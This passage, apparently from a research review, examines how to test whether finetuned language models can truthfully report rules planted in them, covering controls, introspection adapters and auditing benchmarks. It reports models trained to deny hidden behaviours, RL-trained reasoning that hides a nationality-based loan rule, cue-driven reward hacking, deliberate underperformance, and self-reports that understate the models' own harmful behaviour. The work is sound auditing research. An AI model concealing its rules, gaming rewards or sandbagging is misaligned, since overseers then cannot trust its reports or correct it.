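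The tester can check line 1 with a conflict set and line 2 by reading the answer, but line 3 doesn't follow, because both could be true by coincidence. The argument also needs the premise that the model gives this answer because it follows this rule, and would have answered differently if it had learned another. Testers can't assume this, because training can teach a model a statement separately from a policy, as it did in the Pando models that decide by one rule and give another as their reason.

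Part of the missing premise is measurable. Let p be how often a model that follows the leather rule says "leather", and q how often a similar model that follows some other rule says it. If p and q are equal, the statement is no evidence about the rule. If p is 60 percent and q is 5 percent, the statement multiplies the odds that the model follows the leather rule by 12. Even then, the model may have arrived at its answer by guessing, inferring the rule from its own output, picking up a general change in tone, or describing how AI assistants usually behave.

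### A lucky guess

In one version of the table-lookup task from the previous section, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but when the experimenters asked the untrained model, it guessed addition about as often. Addition is the obvious guess for a rule that turns two numbers into one. The trained model may still have known the rule, but its correct statements were not evidence that it did.

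The control is to ask the base model the same question, in the same words and equally often. Here are invented results for two car models, with 100 answers from each model before and after training:

| Rule | Base model states it | Trained model states it | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if the price is low | 50% | 60% | 10 points | −4 to 24 |
| Buy if the interior is leather | 4% | 40% | 36 points | 26 to 46 |

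The price model states its rule more often, but the leather model provides much better evidence. The price model's gain could easily be zero.

The price model also had less room to improve. Suppose a trained model knows its rule with probability k and otherwise guesses as the base model did. If b is the base model's rate, the trained model's rate is p = k + (1 − k)b, so

k = (p − b)/(1 − b)

This gives 20 percent for the price model and 37.5 percent for the leather model.

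The formula assumes that training doesn't change how the model guesses, but it often does. Suppose the base model refuses to answer 60 percent of the time and says "leather" in 10 percent of its answers, or 4 percent of the time overall. Training that only stopped the refusals would raise this to 10 percent without teaching the model anything about leather. Testers should therefore also ask models trained in the same way on other rules. If those models say "leather" 10 percent of the time, only 30 of the 36 points need explaining. The shuffled-name baseline of Treutlein and colleagues works the same way within a single model.

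### Reading the rule off the answer

A model that has started to answer can infer the rule from the words it has already written. In the post *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a writer called rife finetuned GPT-4o on ten answers, each with five lines that began with H, E, L, L and O. None of the answers mentioned the pattern. In a new conversation, rife asked the model what was special about its responses and told it to explain early in its reply. The first line began with "Hi there!", and the second was "Every line starts with the next letter in 'Hello.'"

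By then the model had written an H and an E, and rife's question had opened with "hello". A model that pays attention to first letters could have inferred the pattern from these clues. One commenter got ordinary GPT-4o to behave similarly by telling it to pay attention to the first letter of each line, with "hello" still in the prompt. When rife dropped the greeting, the finetuned model named the pattern no earlier than the third line, after it had written H, E and L.

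Rarer words would be a better test, but rife had trouble with them. Ten examples that spelled ICANSEE didn't get the model to follow the pattern, and at first even 250 examples weren't enough. A higher learning rate solved that problem, but rife reported no model that could name a rarer word. The early failures aren't evidence against self-knowledge, because a model that doesn't write the acrostic has no acrostic to report. Another commenter pointed out that a model must represent something like the target word to write the acrostic at all. That seems right, but the explanation may still have drawn on the letters already in the text rather than on that representation.

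A clearer case involves *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as a modest form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models, but asked for either a factual or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting.

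Song and colleagues also showed the sentences to other models. The model that had written a sentence judged its sampling temperature no better than a model that had only read it, and neither did better than chance. They compare this kind of report to one from a patient who wakes up and reads a thermometer, since the patient may get the right answer but so would anyone else in the room.

To rule this explanation out, the tester has to ask about the rule before the model has produced any relevant output. The question has to come in a new conversation with no earlier verdicts, and the model has to answer without written reasoning, where it could judge a few cars first. Plunkett and colleagues met this condition by never putting a model's choices in the same context as its reports.

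Acrostics make the control harder to apply because the model's answer also follows the rule. Even a one-word reply of "Hello" might only reflect a learned habit of starting with H. Experimenters could list five words that begin with H (hello, heart, house, honey and horse) and ask the model for the number of the word it was trained on. A model that doesn't know its word would still be most likely to guess "hello", so they should also train models on the other four words and check whether each picks its own.

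Even when asked early, a model can work out internally what it would do and report the result. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own responses. But a model that chooses between cars is using its own policy when it internally compares a car with a leather interior to one with cloth, so this is more a limited kind of self-knowledge than a rival explanation.

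### A change in tone

Training a model to take risks may also make words like "bold" and "gamble" more likely in every context, including in its answers to questions about itself. The model would then call itself risk-seeking without having any description of how it chooses.

Some evidence for this is that a model needs little training to produce a self-report. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used three tasks from earlier work by Betley and colleagues. One model learned to choose risky options and another to write insecure code. The third task was a word game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word without saying it first. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

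They trained some models with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. This is the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, and it can push the layer's output only along one direction, though it can push harder on some inputs than on others. A *steering vector* is simpler still, because it adds the same vector every time. These are the percentages of answers that the researchers classified as self-aware:

| What they added to the base model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
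|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A single direction did almost as well as the full adapter, except in the word game, where the rank-1 adapter fell 6 to 12 points short.

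The vectors were specific to their tasks. When the researchers applied vectors from the risky-choice task to the questions about code, only 18 to 22 percent of the answers counted as self-aware. Applying the code vectors to the risky-choice questions gave 10 or 11 percent. This is evidence against the simplest version of the tone explanation, in which finetuning makes a model agree with any unflattering description of itself. It doesn't rule out a separate tone for each task, such as boldness for lotteries and carelessness for code. The study tested transfer between only these two tasks and gives no rates for untrained models, so the 10 to 22 percent could be slight transfer or just the baseline rate.

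Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to make safe choices, extracted the direction that its adapter added, and translated it into words. The ten closest words included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which let models identify cities, define functions and report their attitude to risk at least as well as the adapters did.

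A vector like this could explain the self-report without any self-knowledge. On this reading, the vector pushes the model towards caution, so the model picks the safe lottery and also the word "safety" when a question offers "risk or safety". The choices and the report would then have a common cause, but the report wouldn't be based on the choices.

An experiment by Cocola (2025) fits this reading. He finetuned GPT-4o to prefer either risky or safe options, using varied everyday scenarios for some models and bare lotteries with random probabilities for others. All the models learned their preferences, but those trained on scenarios described their attitude to risk much more clearly. The risk-seeking scenario model most often called itself "bold". It also showed a stronger preference for high-risk careers and even for conspiracy media, which its training data never mentioned. The lottery models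 changed less in these other respects, and their self-reports were inconsistent. They most often called themselves "optimistic" whether they had learned to seek risk or avoid it. The models that reported their preference more clearly were therefore also the ones whose general character had changed more.

The same mechanism can also be read as a form of self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents a concept such as caution, which it uses for many tasks, and that finetuning pushes the model towards it. The same internal state would then control what the model chooses and be available for it to describe. Awareness of a preference may consist of little more than that. The simplicity of the mechanism isn't an objection, since any ability must have some mechanism.

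Tone doesn't explain every report either. For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors only at the code name, so the model treated "City 50337" as Paris without becoming more Parisian in general.

The two readings predict the same answers as long as one concept drives both the choices and the report, so the informative cases are those in which behaviour and report come apart. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found some. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a misaligned one. The harmful answers below are the percentage of questions that got at least one in ten attempts:

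| Training data | Harmful answers | Identified as the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues explain the top row by saying that training gave the model a malicious character, and that such a character describes itself as malicious. This explanation does not require the model to have access to its internal states. For the other rows, they suggest that training strengthened the traits behind harmful answers but not the ones behind self-description. In every model, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated.

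*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Its models described themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training, which the paper attributes to internal representations that track behaviour. But corrective training also changes the model's character, and that change would have the same effect on its self-description. The security and legal models are harder to reconcile with the favourable view, since they were among the most harmful and still identified as well behaved.

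A tester can control for tone by choosing rules that no tone could convey. For example, one model could learn to gamble when the prize is money but choose the safe option when it is time off, and another could learn the reverse. Both would take equal risk on average. If each model's self-reports correctly name the prize it gambles for, a general change in tone can't explain them. Self-reports failed for the risk-taking triggers that Wang and colleagues tested, which had this conditional form. The 100 characters that Plunkett and colleagues used are also hard to explain by tone, because each had five random weights that no single mood would produce together.

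Testers can also ask about related traits that the training did not target. Suppose the leather model reports giving as much weight to heated seats and a sunroof, although neither affects its verdicts. It has then probably acquired a preference for luxury and is describing that preference, mentioning leather only because leather is luxurious.

### A theory of AI assistants

A model can also describe itself correctly because it knows what AI assistants are like. If asked whether it gives in when users push back, it may say "sometimes" because language models sometimes do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how much of models' self-description comes from this general knowledge. The study used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking company policy, and twelve model configurations from six companies.

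Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. In one, the conditions were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject after the user objected. The model then had to predict its own rate for each condition. A good predictor would give higher figures for the subjects in which it really did give in more often. Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations with measured behaviour were:

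| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
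| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The gap between the two kinds of question (0.24 versus 0.28) is within the margin of error.

Comparing individual models with the 0.35 puts them at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem in another comparison, where they checked each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models, so a model's description of itself fit the others almost as well as it fit the model itself.

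These results matter only where models differ from each other. To estimate how much there was to know about a particular model, the researchers calculated

1 − (r_pool/c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56 percent of the measurable variation is specific to the model. This share ranged from about 4 percent for accuracy on exam subjects to about 97 percent for policy violations by a simulated airline agent. Failure on the exam subjects is unsurprising because all models find roughly the same subjects hard. Failure on the airline task seems to be stronger evidence against self-knowledge, although the models had to forecast long conversations from the opening situation alone, which would be difficult even with good self-knowledge.

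The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. When given only a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that the models already had, not planted rules. With an existing tendency, the researcher has to separate what is specific to one model from what all models share, and little may be specific. But other models don't share a rule drawn at random. Nothing written about AI assistants indicates whether this car model prefers leather or cloth, so general knowledge of AI assistants can't predict its preference better than chance. The objection doesn't undermine the weight reports that Plunkett and colleagues collected, because the base models had the same general knowledge and could hardly report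 the weights at all.

Planting a rule doesn't help if the rule is typical of AI assistants. A model trained to flatter users could correctly report that it flatters users just by describing chatbots. For such rules, the tester should also ask the same question about "AI assistants in general" and ask the original question of models that learned other rules. The generic question also helps with the leather rule. If the car model says that every AI assistant would buy the leather car, it has learned something about leather and the verdicts but hasn't connected it to itself in particular.

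Training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the finetuning also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Anyone who trains a model to report its rule should therefore measure the rule again afterwards.

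### What "awareness" can mean

Researchers use words like "awareness" and "introspection" for several abilities, and each needs different controls.

| What "the model is aware of its rule" means | What has to be true | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | The statement matches the policy more often than a guess would | Ask the base model and models trained on other rules |
| Report that depends on the rule | A different rule would have led to a different statement | Train on rules with the same tone but different content |
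| Report about itself | The model distinguishes its own rule from what AI systems generally do | Ask about AI in general; compare other models' answers |
| Privileged access | The model does better than an outsider could | Give a second model the same evidence |

An accurate report is enough for an auditor who only wants a hypothesis to test. It doesn't matter where the word "leather" came from if the auditor is going to swap the interiors and check.

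Comsa and Shanahan's definition requires somewhat more. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The steering-vector reports seem to qualify. A model's correct guess about its temperature, based on a sentence it wrote, also seems to qualify, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the guess.

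Song and colleagues object that this leaves out why introspection is useful, which is that it could replace an outside evaluator. They require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The model must be able to access the information because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's inputs and outputs must be unable to recover it reliably.

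The two definitions can give different results for the leather rule. An outsider can find the rule by changing one field at a time, which takes perhaps a few dozen queries, while asking the model takes one. A reliable answer might therefore count as privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition, because it takes fewer queries. It can't count under Aoki and colleagues' definition, because an outsider can infer the rule from the inputs and outputs. That definition suits facts that never appear in the text. For instance, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher added a pattern for writing in capital letters to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

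The usual test is to train two models on the same information about one of them and see which predicts that one's behaviour better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, so larger ones might still have an advantage in predicting themselves.

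For a planted rule, the second model could be trained on the same listings. It would learn the leather rule too and could state it just as well, so stating the intended rule can never pass this test. A report of how a model departs from the rule could pass. Suppose two copies of a model are trained on the same listings with a price threshold of $40,000, but one actually switches its verdict at $37,000 and the other at $46,000. If each copy reliably reports its own figure, the listings can't explain the difference. To pass the test, each copy would also have to report its figure more accurately than a model trained on that copy's verdicts.

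## When a model follows the rule without stating it

A wrong or missing statement can mislead a tester too. If a car model follows the leather rule but answers "low mileage" or "I don't know" when asked for the rule, the tester might conclude that the model has no access to it. This is a *false negative* if the model does have access and something else kept the rule out of its answer.

The tester should first check that the model shows the behaviour it is expected to report. Six of the 13 AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues screened didn't clearly show their planted behaviour. If a model trained to flatter users rarely does so, its denial may be correct.

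How much evidence a model's silence about the rule provides also depends on the question. Suppose models that can access their rule mention it in only 10 percent of answers to this question. Even a model with access would then give 20 answers in a row without "leather" 12 percent of the time, and 50 in a row 0.5 percent of the time. But the tester needs evidence for the 10 percent figure. One way to get it is to train a copy on the same listings plus some documents that state the rule, then ask that copy the same question. If the copy never mentions leather either, thousands more answers without "leather" from the original model won't show whether it can access the rule.

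Four causes can keep a rule out of the answer, and each has its own check:

| Why the car model doesn't name leather | Check |
|---|---|
| It can't put the rule into words | State the rule in the prompt and ask the model to explain a verdict by it |
| Training damaged its ability to talk | Ask it to explain an unrelated decision |
| The question doesn't reach the rule | Ask in other forms, including a choice between options |
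| Training taught it a different answer | Ask the version saved before that training |

### When the rule doesn't get into words

A model may lack a concept it needs to state the rule, as Ryd's models perhaps did with the "hot" squares of their board game. If the model can explain verdicts correctly once the prompt states the rule, it can express the concept, and its failure to state the rule has another cause.

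Whether a model can state a rule it follows may depend on where it stores the rule. Atkinson and colleagues investigated this in the two checkpoints of their 32-billion-parameter model. Both chose well for the fictional characters, but only the later one could report its preferences. The researchers trained small adapters on top of each checkpoint, each for one new character. This gave them 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same preferences, but only one could report them.

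They then estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. In the models that reported well, both contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the others, the contribution to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to the choices peaked at layer 49. The preference apparently entered the computation too late to affect the reports.

The overlap between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the models that reported well and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Individual scores varied so much that some models that reported well scored no higher than some of the others. Atkinson and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as strong evidence that a particular model's reports are wrong.

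### Damage to the words themselves

Narrow training can make a model worse at conversation in general, as it did with the Pando models. To check for this, the tester could tell the car model to rent the cheaper of two flats and then ask why it picked that one. If it answers only "yes", the tester can't conclude anything from its failure to mention leather.

The damage can also be limited to the words the answer requires. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The SFT version learned from the model's own recipes after a program replaced these ingredients with substitutes. The RL version got a higher reward the more of the five it left out. Neither version was told of a ban during training.

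| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ingredient list contains none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Number of the five it names as ones it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Mentions at least one of the five when asked what a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The bottom row suggests a simpler explanation for the middle row than a lack of self-knowledge. The RL reward penalised the words in every context, so the model largely stopped mentioning butter, even when describing other people's cooking. It can't state that it avoids butter if it won't write the word. A general chat test could miss this, so the unrelated question should call for the same vocabulary as the expected answer. For the car model, the tester could ask what saddles are usually made of.

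### Questions that don't reach the rule

Agarwal also asked the trained model which ingredients it would use. Its answers predicted whether an ingredient would appear in its recipes 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for a guess based on how often the model avoided each ingredient overall. Agarwal concludes that the model fails only at listing its constraints on request. That may be too generous. Writing an ingredient list is very close to the trained task, so the model may just be following its rule in a slightly different format.

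Asking the model to list the avoided ingredients does seem to be a poor test, though. Agarwal added 20 question-and-answer pairs naming all five ingredients to the SFT data, and the score still didn't recover. Either 20 examples were too few to teach the answer, or the question didn't elicit it. In both cases, a low score is weak evidence about whether the model can access the rule.

Asking a model to compare two situations can help when it gives the same answer to every question. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to user pushback 0 percent of the time in every exam subject, which couldn't show which subjects were worse. When models chose which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour, the average correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22. Some of that correlation probably comes from general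 knowledge about AI assistants, so a tester who gets a better answer this way still needs the controls for correct statements.

### Training that teaches a different answer

Some models give a wrong answer because researchers trained them to. The AuditBench models, for example, went through a second stage of training to stop them admitting to their hidden behaviour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeats the training procedure for four behaviours and describes two versions of this stage. One penalises conversations in which the model resists an interrogator poorly, and the other trains the model to imitate conversations in which it resists successfully.

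The tester can ask the same questions of the model saved between the two training stages. If that model states its behaviour and the final model doesn't, the second stage is the cause. If neither states it, the other causes are still possible. The Pando models with false explanations learned their verdicts and false reasons at the same time, so they have no earlier version to test. The tester would have to train a new copy on the verdicts alone.

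Ordinary chat training can have a similar effect, since it teaches models to describe themselves as helpful and harmless. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models were withholding information by using a survey method in which respondents say only how many items on a list are true of them, so they never have to admit to a particular one. The method didn't recover the missing information for any behaviour on which direct questions had failed. The models also answered consistently when questions were repeated. Neither withholding nor random variation seems to explain the poor self-reports in that study.

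### Written reasoning that leaves out the rule

The rule can also be missing from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, even though nobody has to ask about the rule to get that reasoning.

In a preliminary experiment from 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to decide on loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote out its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. The researchers used RL to reward recommendations that followed a hidden rule, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

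The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applicants, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, usually in a summary of the application. In two applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model described this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

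To find out whether the reasoning affected the decision, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They swapped the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning as it was and had the model recommend again. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have changed if they had depended only on the nationality in the application.

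The written reasoning influenced the decision even though it left out the rule. A commenter suggested that the model effectively decides first, writes a justification, and then bases its final answer on that justification. Many of the texts ended with a sentence such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which made the recommendation obvious. When the researchers kept the reasoning but let the model add to it, 75 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning, about 37 percent did.

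Someone reading a single response would find a plausible argument about money. To detect the rule, the reader has to compare responses to applications that differ only in nationality. The same check works on the verdicts.

Chat models may avoid naming nationality because it is an unacceptable reason to refuse a loan. But when the rule used a more acceptable criterion, such as education or occupation, the model still didn't cite it much more often after training. Where there were small changes, RL tended to make the model cite an attribute more if responses that used it were already more often correct before training. RL can reinforce a statement only if the model sometimes makes it, and before training the model hardly ever cited nationality to justify a decision.

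These results cover only what the model wrote before deciding, so it might still have named nationality if asked directly. The counts for the other criteria are also uncertain, because a language model judged whether each response used the attribute as a reason.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

If RL can only reinforce admissions that already occur, teaching a model to make them before RL might help. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took exam questions and added cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. For two kinds of cue, they collected responses in which the cue had changed the model's answer but the model didn't acknowledge it. Another model then edited the reasoning to admit the influence, and they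 finetuned Llama on the edited responses.

Next, they ran RL that rewarded the wrong answers the cues pointed to. These are the results for five kinds of cue that weren't in the admission training:

| Training before RL | Admits the cue's influence, before RL | After RL | Follows a cue without admitting it, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To admit their influence | 43% | 94% | 6% |

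The first two columns count only answers that a cue influenced, and the last counts all answers. Using RL to train the model to ignore cues instead taught it to follow them, and after training its answers almost never mentioned that it had done so.

The 94 percent figure is useful for detecting the behaviour but is weak evidence of self-knowledge. By the end of RL, cues decided practically every answer, so a model that always wrote "I have a hint that the answer is C" would be right. The figures from before RL are more informative, because the model admitted 43 percent of the real influences and correctly claimed no influence in 97 percent of the cases where the cue had no effect. That is clearly better than confessing every time, though the five cues were fairly similar to the two in training.

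The admissions also come before the answer, so they may help produce it. Turpin and colleagues suggest that their training makes it easier for RL to teach a model to exploit cues through explicit reasoning than silently. In that case, the training partly changed how the model reaches its answers, and the higher rate doesn't show that the model could have described its earlier process. Reporting a cue is also easier than reporting the leather rule, because the cue is in the prompt.

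### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues published a more general method in April 2026. They call the result an *introspection adapter*, and build it as follows:

1. They finetune hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy its own small adapter and its own known behaviour. One copy adds errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. They write a first-person description of each behaviour and pair it with general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual.
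3. They attach one new adapter to all the copies, keep everything else frozen, and train it to make each copy give its own description.
4. They collect reports from copies left out of step 3, have another model score their accuracy, and use DPO to favour accurate reports over less accurate ones.
5. They attach the finished adapter to a new finetune of the same base model and ask it the same kinds of question.

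In step 3, copy i runs on the weights W + Δᵢ + A, where W is the base model, Δᵢ holds the changes that gave this copy its behaviour, and A is the shared adapter. W, A and the questions are the same for every copy, so any systematic difference between the reports must come from Δᵢ. If two copies correctly report different rules, the information about those rules is in their own weights.

The adapter worked on many models trained to deny their behaviour. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. An auditing agent identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time when it had access to the adapter, and 53 percent with the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit dozens of flaws in how its answers were scored. With the adapter, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of 52 such habits, up from 2, but never stated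 the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores.

The adapter's weakness is that it tends to report behaviours from its training set even on models that have none of them. Deliberate underperformance was mentioned in 33.0 percent of the reports from two models trained to underperform on purpose, and in 15.8 percent of the reports from AuditBench models, which don't have this behaviour. A report that mentions it therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is underperforming on purpose. If an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this, one such report raises it to about 19 percent.

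### Where the adapter fails

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an introspection adapter on seven finetunes of Qwen3-14B that had a hidden behaviour and one that didn't. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if at least one of its five answers described the behaviour.

| What the model learned | Successful questions |
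|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases into English answers | 100% |
| Formats answers as a computer terminal session | 100% |
| Gives harmful advice after training on poisoned fish recipes | 37% |
| Control: nothing hidden, slightly more thorough answers | 36% |
| Brings up German nationalism after training on old German city names | 33% |
| Gives false answers | 8% |
| Rephrases tasks as requests for cooperation | Near 0% |
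| Answers entirely in French | 0% |

It is hard to see why a model would know that it inserts French phrases but not that it answers in French. The two perfect scores may not test new behaviours, because both behaviours fell into the adapter's training set when Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of Shenoy and colleagues' data. Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split. The success rate also depended on how the model was trained. Using different LoRA settings to retrain the model that inserts French phrases lowered the rate from 100 to 10 percent.

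For the two behaviours at the bottom of the table, at least 99 percent of the adapter's answers confidently described some other behaviour. On the control, the finetuned model without any adapter mentioned its thoroughness for 55 percent of the questions. With the adapter, this fell to 36 percent, and most of the wrong answers were invented quirks.

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model. They average the model's internal activations on prompts from its finetuning data, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as the direction of the learned behaviour. They train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model completes sentences about itself, such as one that begins by admitting that users might find something unusual. Another training term keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of performing it.

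This method succeeded on 66 percent of the questions on average, compared with 39 percent for the introspection adapter, and reduced invented behaviours from 59 to 29 percent of all answers. To test whether the method only summarises the finetuning data, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to five checkpoints of a model learning to answer in French after a trigger. The data was the same throughout, but the success rate was at most 8 percent while the model had barely learned the behaviour and rose above 50 percent once it had.

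But neither method recovers the condition for a behaviour. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but make up the condition for when it does. With the leather rule, the condition is the only thing to report, because the model answers yes or no for every car, so an adapter that only gets it to report that it turns down some cars isn't useful.

### Changes that nobody planted

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied side effects of finetuning, using 213 public adapters for two base models. Most of the adapters' creators presumably weren't trying to change safety behaviour, but training on harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. The researchers gave every model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and measured whether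 it had become safer or riskier than its base model.

They then trained introspection adapters to report these changes in nine of the categories. They also tested a *delta-aware* version, which receives the base model's output at each layer and the change due to finetuning as separate inputs. For comparison, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and outputs a label such as "slightly riskier". These scores average accuracy with a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight:

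| Method | New models, trained categories | Trained models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the finetuned model | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always giving the most common label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The finetuned models contained information about the change even though they did worse than random guessing when asked about it directly. Both adapters and the probe could extract some of this information. In the hardest test, with new models and new categories, the ordinary adapter was barely better than always giving the most common label, and only the delta-aware adapter was clearly better. Unlike the probe, both adapters can also write a description of the change, and their descriptions were much better than those from the models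 without an adapter.

### Prior access or a new decoder

When an adapter gets a silent model to name its rule, the adapter may have learned to translate differences in weights into words. The rule would then have been present in the model, as its behaviour already showed, but not available for it to report. The adapter's success therefore doesn't establish that the model had access to the rule all along, or that its earlier silence was a false negative. Singh and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to study introspection in models without special training, since finetuning may build a mechanism for the particular task.

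Held-out rules and models without a planted rule can eliminate some of the less interesting explanations. Suppose researchers train an adapter on car models whose rules use seven of the ten facts, leaving out the interior and two others. They then test it on new models with rules about the seven facts, on models with rules about the other three, and on models trained on random verdicts. Here are three invented results:

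| What the adapter does | Names the rule, seven trained facts | Names the rule, three held-out facts | Names a rule when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the kinds of rule it trained on | 95% | 4% | 90% |
| Reads new rules but always reports one | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Reads new rules and can report that there is none | 90% | 70% | 5% |

All three adapters would look equally good at naming rules if the test had no held-out facts. The test also needs models trained on random verdicts to tell the last two adapters apart, since only the last one can be trusted when nobody knows whether there is a rule. The researchers would need to include some models trained on random verdicts in the adapter's training set too, or it would never learn to answer that there is no rule.

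Even the best of these adapters could be a general-purpose decoder. Shenoy and colleagues argue that theirs draws out an ability the models already had, because very small adapters also work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. A single fixed vector, which is too simple to translate anything, raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. This is good evidence that some reports need only a small change to the model. But the rate without an adapter was low, so the argument doesn't account for most of the full adapter's improvement. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters necessarily produce introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

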